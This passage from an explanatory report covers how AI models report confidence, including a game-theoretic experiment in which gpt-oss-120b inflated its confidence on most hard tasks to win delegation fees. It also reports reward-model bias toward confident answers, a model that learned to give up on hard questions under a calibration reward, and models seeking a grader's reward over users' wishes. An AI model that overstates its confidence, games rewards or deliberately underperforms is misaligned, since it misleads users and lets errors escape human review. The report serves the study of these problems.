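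On mathematics problems, the method cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best single-score method. It also gave the best Brier score and AUROC, with accuracy within 2.1 points of the best. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it gave the best ECE but not the best Brier score or AUROC. On new tasks, it had the best ECE and Brier score for a set of hard science questions and a trivia set, but not for SimpleQA.

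These rewards compare the report with the correct answer, not with any internal signal, so better calibration doesn't prove that the report has become more faithful to the model's internal confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some evidence that calibration training can make the report more faithful. After this training, Llama-3-8B stated low confidence in many wrong answers that it had previously given with high confidence. The training mainly refined how the late layers turned activations into a score, rather than simply lowering every score.

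Even after training, a model's stated confidence may not reflect all the information inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced a similar method, DCPO, on Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition mathematics, using probes trained on a different set of problems. The probe for the trained model had an AUROC of 0.929, while the best of the other signals, which included stated confidence, reached 0.865. For the model without this training, the figures were 0.894 and 0.752. After recalibration, the trained model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the raw probe (0.125 compared with 0.143). A deployer who only needs usable probabilities could therefore do without the probe, but the probe would still be better for choosing cases to review.

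*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a failed attempt to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and set the target confidence according to how many answers were right. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was correct. After fine-tuning on these, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all the remaining examples had a high target, so the model had hardly any examples of when to state low confidence.

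Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come from the fine-tuning alone. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects that was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to only 0.616. Accuracy on trivia was again lower than before training, at 49.7%.

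The retrained model gave almost every answer one of two confidence scores. Answers it rated at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it rated at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Recalibration could replace the two scores with 77% and 22%, but if a deployer accepted the higher-scoring half of the answers, about 23% of them would still be wrong.

This kind of training also becomes outdated quickly. Yona and colleagues point out that examples of suitable doubt reflect what a model knew when they were collected. Old examples can teach a later version to say "I don't know" about facts it has since learned, or to sound certain about facts it has lost. A developer therefore has to collect new answers from each version before training it to report its confidence.

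## An experiment in which the model gains by being trusted

The gaps between stated and internal confidence in the previous section arose without any reward for exaggeration, but such a reward can also create a gap. If an AI company earns a fee for every task that customers hand to its model, it loses business when the model admits doubt. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) worked out what a self-interested agent would report under this kind of incentive, and then tested a language model under the same incentive.

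### Players and payoffs

The game has two players, a user and an AI agent, and lasts two rounds. In each round the user has a task worth r. She can do it herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee c to try. Let d be 1 if she delegates and 0 if she doesn't, and let z be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The payoffs in each round are

$$\text{user: } rz - cd - e(1-d) \qquad\qquad \text{agent: } cd$$

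so the agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds.

Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. The agent knows which, and reports either high or low confidence. If its chance of success is p, delegating is worthwhile for the user when

$$pr - c > r - e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}$$

This is the escalation formula from the second section, where e − c is the extra cost of doing the work by hand and r is the cost of an error. In the experiment, r was 1, c was 0.1 and e was 0.5, so the threshold was 60%. The agent had an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, so a fully informed user would delegate only the easy ones.

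The agent has two hidden traits, ability and honesty, which stay fixed for the whole game. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent finds 20% easy. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it more in fees. The user starts with a probability for each trait and updates both by Bayes' rule. She learns whether the agent can succeed at a task only if she delegates it.

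### Why honest reporting breaks down

In round 2, the agent has no future fees to protect, so if the user delegates whenever she sees a high report, every strategic agent reports high.

The incentive to bluff is less obvious in round 1, because a failed bluff could cost the agent its next fee. Suppose the user believed that even strategic agents told the truth in round 1. She would take every high report to mean an easy task, and since easy tasks fail 15% of the time, she would attribute a failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. Every strategic agent with a hard task would therefore bluff, and the user's belief would be wrong. So honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a state in which each player's behaviour is the best response to the other's.

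The experiment's values show how much depends on what the user expects. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it has high ability. The agent reports high confidence, and she delegates.

| What she thinks strategic agents do in round 1 | Outcome | Belief in honesty | Belief in high ability | Chance that a high report in round 2 succeeds |
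|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Success | 50% | 80% | 72% |
| Tell the truth | Failure | 50% | 80% | 72% |
| Always report high | Success | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| Always report high | Failure | 13% | 36% | 45% |

If she expects the truth, she will delegate again whatever the outcome. If she expects bluffing, a failure brings the last figure below 60% and she stops delegating. A success instead raises her belief in the agent's ability but slightly lowers her belief in its honesty, because strategic agents also get lucky on hard tasks.

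### Full inflation, partial inflation and false modesty

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its patience and its reputation. Let δ be the weight it puts on the round 1 fee and 1 − δ the weight on the round 2 fee. If a single failure would end the user's trust, as in the last row of the table, a bluff on a hard task earns δc now and loses (1 − δ)c with 85% probability. Bluffing on every hard task is then the equilibrium when

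$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta > 0.46$$

In equilibrium, a more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. Bluffing every time would make its expected loss too large, but if it never bluffed, the user would attribute failures to bad luck and bluffing would again carry no penalty. The rate of bluffing depends on the user's starting beliefs but not on how patient the agent is. With both beliefs at 50%, the agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. At a lower rate, a low report would be too weak as evidence of honesty to keep the user's trust, so reporting low would not be worthwhile.

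If the user starts out 90% sure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, her trust survives a failure, so the agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. A good reputation makes bluffing safe, so it protects the user less than one might expect. In a narrow range of other starting beliefs, the user would stop trusting the agent after any delegated task, even a successful one, and full inflation requires δ to be above one half.

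An agent can also gain by reporting low confidence in an easy task, but only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents give the user a reason not to, because their high reports come from easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely strategic than honest, and that an agent that under-reports also overstates its confidence on some hard tasks.

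These results cover only two rounds and two possible reports. The second round represents everything that comes later, so the experiment captures the choice between a fee now and a reputation later, but not, for example, a slow recovery of trust over many tasks.

### What gpt-oss-120b reported

The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they explained the rules, told the model it was a strategic agent of high ability, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They also gave it its true chance of success, 85% or 15%. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each option in each round. The researchers combined 25 pairs of starting beliefs with four values of δ to make 100 states, and ran each state 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one.

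The model claimed high confidence on 56.0% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 states, and in the most extreme state it bluffed 90% of the time. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain the bluffing, because the prompt stated the model's exact chance of success.

The share of hard tasks on which it bluffed can be compared with the equilibrium, grouped by how secure the agent's reputation was.

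| User's starting trust | δ of 0.45 or less: model | Equilibrium | δ of 0.65: model | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Lost after one failure | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |
| Too low to delegate in equilibrium | 45% | No prediction | 53% | No prediction |

The averages of 56% and 57% match largely by coincidence. Across the nine pairs of starting beliefs in that row, the equilibrium rate ranged from 14% to 93%, while the model's rate hardly varied. The model responded in the right direction to a larger immediate reward, but it did so even where its reputation was safe and patience should have made no difference.

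When the payoffs the model stated for the two reports differed, it chose the one with the higher payoff 95.2% of the time. But it misjudged the user. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. On hard tasks where the round 2 fee was guaranteed, it valued that fee at 44% of its true worth. Several of these mistakes made the model too cautious, so a model that predicted the user better might bluff more.

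The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers ran five versions on the same 100 states, and the version used for the main results produced the least bluffing. When the prompt asked for a report without first requiring the expected payoffs, and described the user in less detail, the model bluffed on 86% of hard tasks. A vendor could therefore change how much a model exaggerates its confidence by editing a product's hidden instructions, without retraining the model.

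### The same incentive on mathematics questions

In a second test, the model had to judge how likely its own answers were to be correct. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and asked each one with two prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The other put the same question in round 1 of the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

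| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled because confidence rose by 3.5 points and accuracy fell by 6.1, so exaggeration accounts for less than half of the increase. The researchers could not explain the fall in accuracy. Accuracy was still lower than with the plain question when they shortened the game prompt, removed the limit on reply length, or dropped an instruction to reason about the user. The game prompt was also much longer than the plain one and told the model to act strategically, so the test does not isolate the effect of the fee.

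The fall in discrimination matters more to a review queue. With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate among accepted answers would have risen from 13.2% to 26.0%. The deployer could learn through recalibration that answers scored 0.9 or more are now correct 74% of the time. But 56% of the scores reported in the game were exactly 1.0, and no function of the score can separate right answers from wrong ones within that group.

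### How much of the loss recalibration can recover

The table compares the agents' reports with honest ones, assuming that every agent is strategic, half of all tasks are easy, and agents bluff at the rates measured in the first test. The last row shows the user's gain per 100 tasks compared with doing them all herself, if she delegates on every high report and values each successful task at 1.

| | Honest reports | Reports as measured |
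|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a high report | 85% | 60% |
| Success rate after a low report | 15% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| User's gain per 100 tasks | 12.5 | −0.3 |

With a record of past outcomes, she could correct her reading of a high report from 85% to its true value, 59.6% before rounding. That is just below the 60% she needs, so she would stop delegating. Recalibration would save her the loss of 0.3 but recover none of the 12.5 she would have gained from honest reports, because the model now gives high reports on both easy and hard tasks.

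Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for both rounds, with a mixture of honest and strategic agents. A naive user, who takes reports at face value, lost 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. To split this loss, the researchers added a sophisticated user, who knows how often agents bluff and responds as well as possible. She recovers 29% of the loss, about 20 of the 68 points, which the researchers attribute to exploitation. The other 71%, about 48 points, comes from lost information and remains however well the user understands the agent. The share from lost information rose from 59% when the user put the chance that an agent was honest at 10% to 95% when she put it at 90%.

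Two assumptions affect these figures. The researchers measured reports only in round 1 and assumed that strategic agents would always report high in round 2, where about two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. They also assumed that low-ability agents bluff as often as high-ability ones. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that its ability was low, so the true loss would be somewhat smaller.

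These calculations also assume that the user is a perfect statistician. Real people need practice to recognize an inflated score, and participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment got it from immediate feedback on every case. Knowing the agent's habits can even make a user do worse. If all agents are strategic and more than 73% of them have high ability, a user who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates how many agents are able does worse than the naive user, because they turn down too much good work.

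The model may still have the information missing from its reported confidence. In the first test, that information was in the prompt, and in the mathematics test, the plain question produced confidence scores that separated right from wrong answers about twice as well. A deployer might therefore get a better score by asking for it in a separate call that mentions no stakes, or by reading an internal signal. Either approach would probably help less if training, rather than the prompt, had caused the model to exaggerate.

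### Why scoring rules fail when the reporter has a stake

The agent could be rewarded for accurate confidence with the Brier score, but honest reporting is then its best policy only if it cares about nothing except the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also have a stake in the decision their forecast will influence.

Suppose an agent earns η times its Brier reward, plus a benefit b whenever its report reaches the threshold for acting alone. Its true chance of being right is a distance d below that threshold. Reporting the threshold value instead of the truth costs ηd² in expected score, so the agent gains from exaggerating when

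$$b > \eta d^2$$

The agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report reaches the threshold, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. With η = 1 and b = 0.01, the agent gains by exaggerating by up to 10 points. At the insurer's threshold of 0.95, it would report 0.95 for every case with a true chance between 85% and 95%. Raising η narrows this range but never eliminates it.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the effect in models other than gpt-oss-120b. Six agents, running on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed a source for 200 web searches, and a coordinator used the two proposals with the highest confidence. The researchers kept the proposals fixed and asked the agents to state their confidence again under different rewards. When agents were rewarded for being chosen, their confidence was 0.218 higher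 than under a neutral request, and 95.8% of those that could move above the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier reward cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The study supports the same conclusion about stakes as the Confidence Game, although it is not a replication, because its agents competed with each other and had no reputation to protect.

Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for the effect of the decision, so that only the score influences the report. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report. The share crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3% with the Brier reward alone to 2.1% with compensation, and to 0.8% under a more elaborate rule that also charged each agent for displacing better proposals. But compensation requires knowing what the decision is worth to the agent. In simulations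 with a 5% error in that value, the coordinator made the same choice as with honest reports only about 15% of the time with simple compensation and 46.5% with the elaborate rule. A company that buys a commercial model can't compensate it or find out exactly what its training rewarded.

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) keep the agent's gain from being allowed to act and raise the threshold for approval. In their example, acting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%, and the gain from being allowed to act offsets a Brier penalty of 0.09 (b/η = 0.09). An agent whose true chance is exactly 40% can therefore exaggerate by up to 30 points without losing overall, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the deployer accepts only reports of 0.7 or more, agents whose true chance is above 40% meet the threshold and the rest don't try. The decisions are the same as with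 honest reports, although every agent between 40% and 70% reports exactly 0.7.

Such a threshold can route cases correctly, but the score no longer works as a probability, because a report of 0.7 could stand for anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The method also works only if the threshold can be raised far enough above the break-even point. If acting is worthwhile only above 95% confidence, a model at 95% can exaggerate by at most 5 points, for a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025. If the model gains more than that by being allowed to act, even a threshold of 1.0 will let through cases that should go to a person. The method is therefore weakest for tasks where an error is many times worse than a review.

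### Incentives learned in training

The agents in both experiments read about their payoffs in the prompt, and gpt-oss-120b was also instructed to maximise its payoff. The results show that models can exaggerate their confidence in response to such an incentive, but not that a model in ordinary use has one. In ordinary use, the incentive would have to come from training, and the evidence for that is less direct.

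An incentive to sound sure could come from training on human preferences, in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people like and then grades the language model's answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which researchers attached random confidence scores to finished answers. Reward models tended to give higher grades to answers with high confidence scores. A language model trained on those grades would score better by sounding sure, even with no fee to gain and no user to persuade.

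Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, varied the reward itself while training small models to answer questions and state their confidence. A reward for correct answers alone, which puts no price on false confidence, produced the most overconfident models. Adding the Brier penalty of the previous section improved calibration, but doubling the weight of that penalty created a new problem. A model with probability p of being right, reporting honestly, then expects a reward of

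$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so giving up on hard questions pays better than trying.

Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this. On a set of questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them, its accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest group and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for the version rewarded only for correct answers. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A deployer who checked only calibration could mistake such a model for an improvement.

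Training models to win approval can also make them less truthful in general. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful or misleading content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often from a low base. For instance, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The study did not measure confidence scores.

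A more direct way to look for learned incentives is to change what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and users want another. If the model then does what the grader rewards, it is seeking reward rather than trying to help. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, and the later versions followed the grader more often. This test did not involve confidence either, but it shows that a perceived reward's influence on behaviour can change between versions of the same model.

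None of these studies trained a model on a reward for being allowed to act without review. It is still unknown whether that reward would produce the bluffing seen in the Confidence Game.

### What an update does to a reputation

The Confidence Game has no model updates. Its agent keeps the same honesty and ability throughout, so the user can learn something about round 2 from the outcome of round 1. The claims below about the consequences of an update are untested inferences from the game.

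After an update, the old model's record is weaker evidence about the model now in use. In the example where both beliefs started at 50%, a success under full inflation raised the user's belief in high ability to 75%. If the vendor then replaces the model, and there is an even chance that the new version's ability is unrelated to the old one's, that belief should fall to about 63%. Her belief in the model's honesty should also move back toward 50%, because new post-training could change how a model reports its confidence even if its accuracy stays the same.

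The prospect of an update could also weaken an agent's incentive to be honest before it happens. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.4 and its user would abandon it after one failure. Bluffing on a hard task gains 0.40 of a fee but has an expected cost of 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51, so an agent that bluffs every time loses money. If there is a 30% chance that an update will erase its record before round 2, the expected cost falls to 0.36 and bluffing becomes profitable. This assumes that users start afresh with each version. If a vendor sells successive versions under one name, its reputation carries over between them, which strengthens the incentive to be honest.

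A threshold chosen to absorb exaggeration would also need a new value. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, suppose an update raises the value of being allowed to act from 0.09 to 0.16. Agents can then exaggerate by up to 40 points instead of 30 without a net loss, and the old threshold of 0.7 accepts cases with a true chance of only 30%. Small changes of this kind are slow to show up in outcomes, because the number of cases needed to detect an exaggeration is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Detecting an exaggeration of 5 points takes about four times as many cases as detecting one of 10.

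Bluffing would be even harder for the insurer to notice than for the user in the game. The user sees the result of every task she delegates, so she can see when a bluff fails. The insurer mostly learns about the claims that go to review, and a bluff would keep a claim from being reviewed. Spot checks of accepted claims would reveal a change only if the insurer counted the new version's results separately from the old one's.
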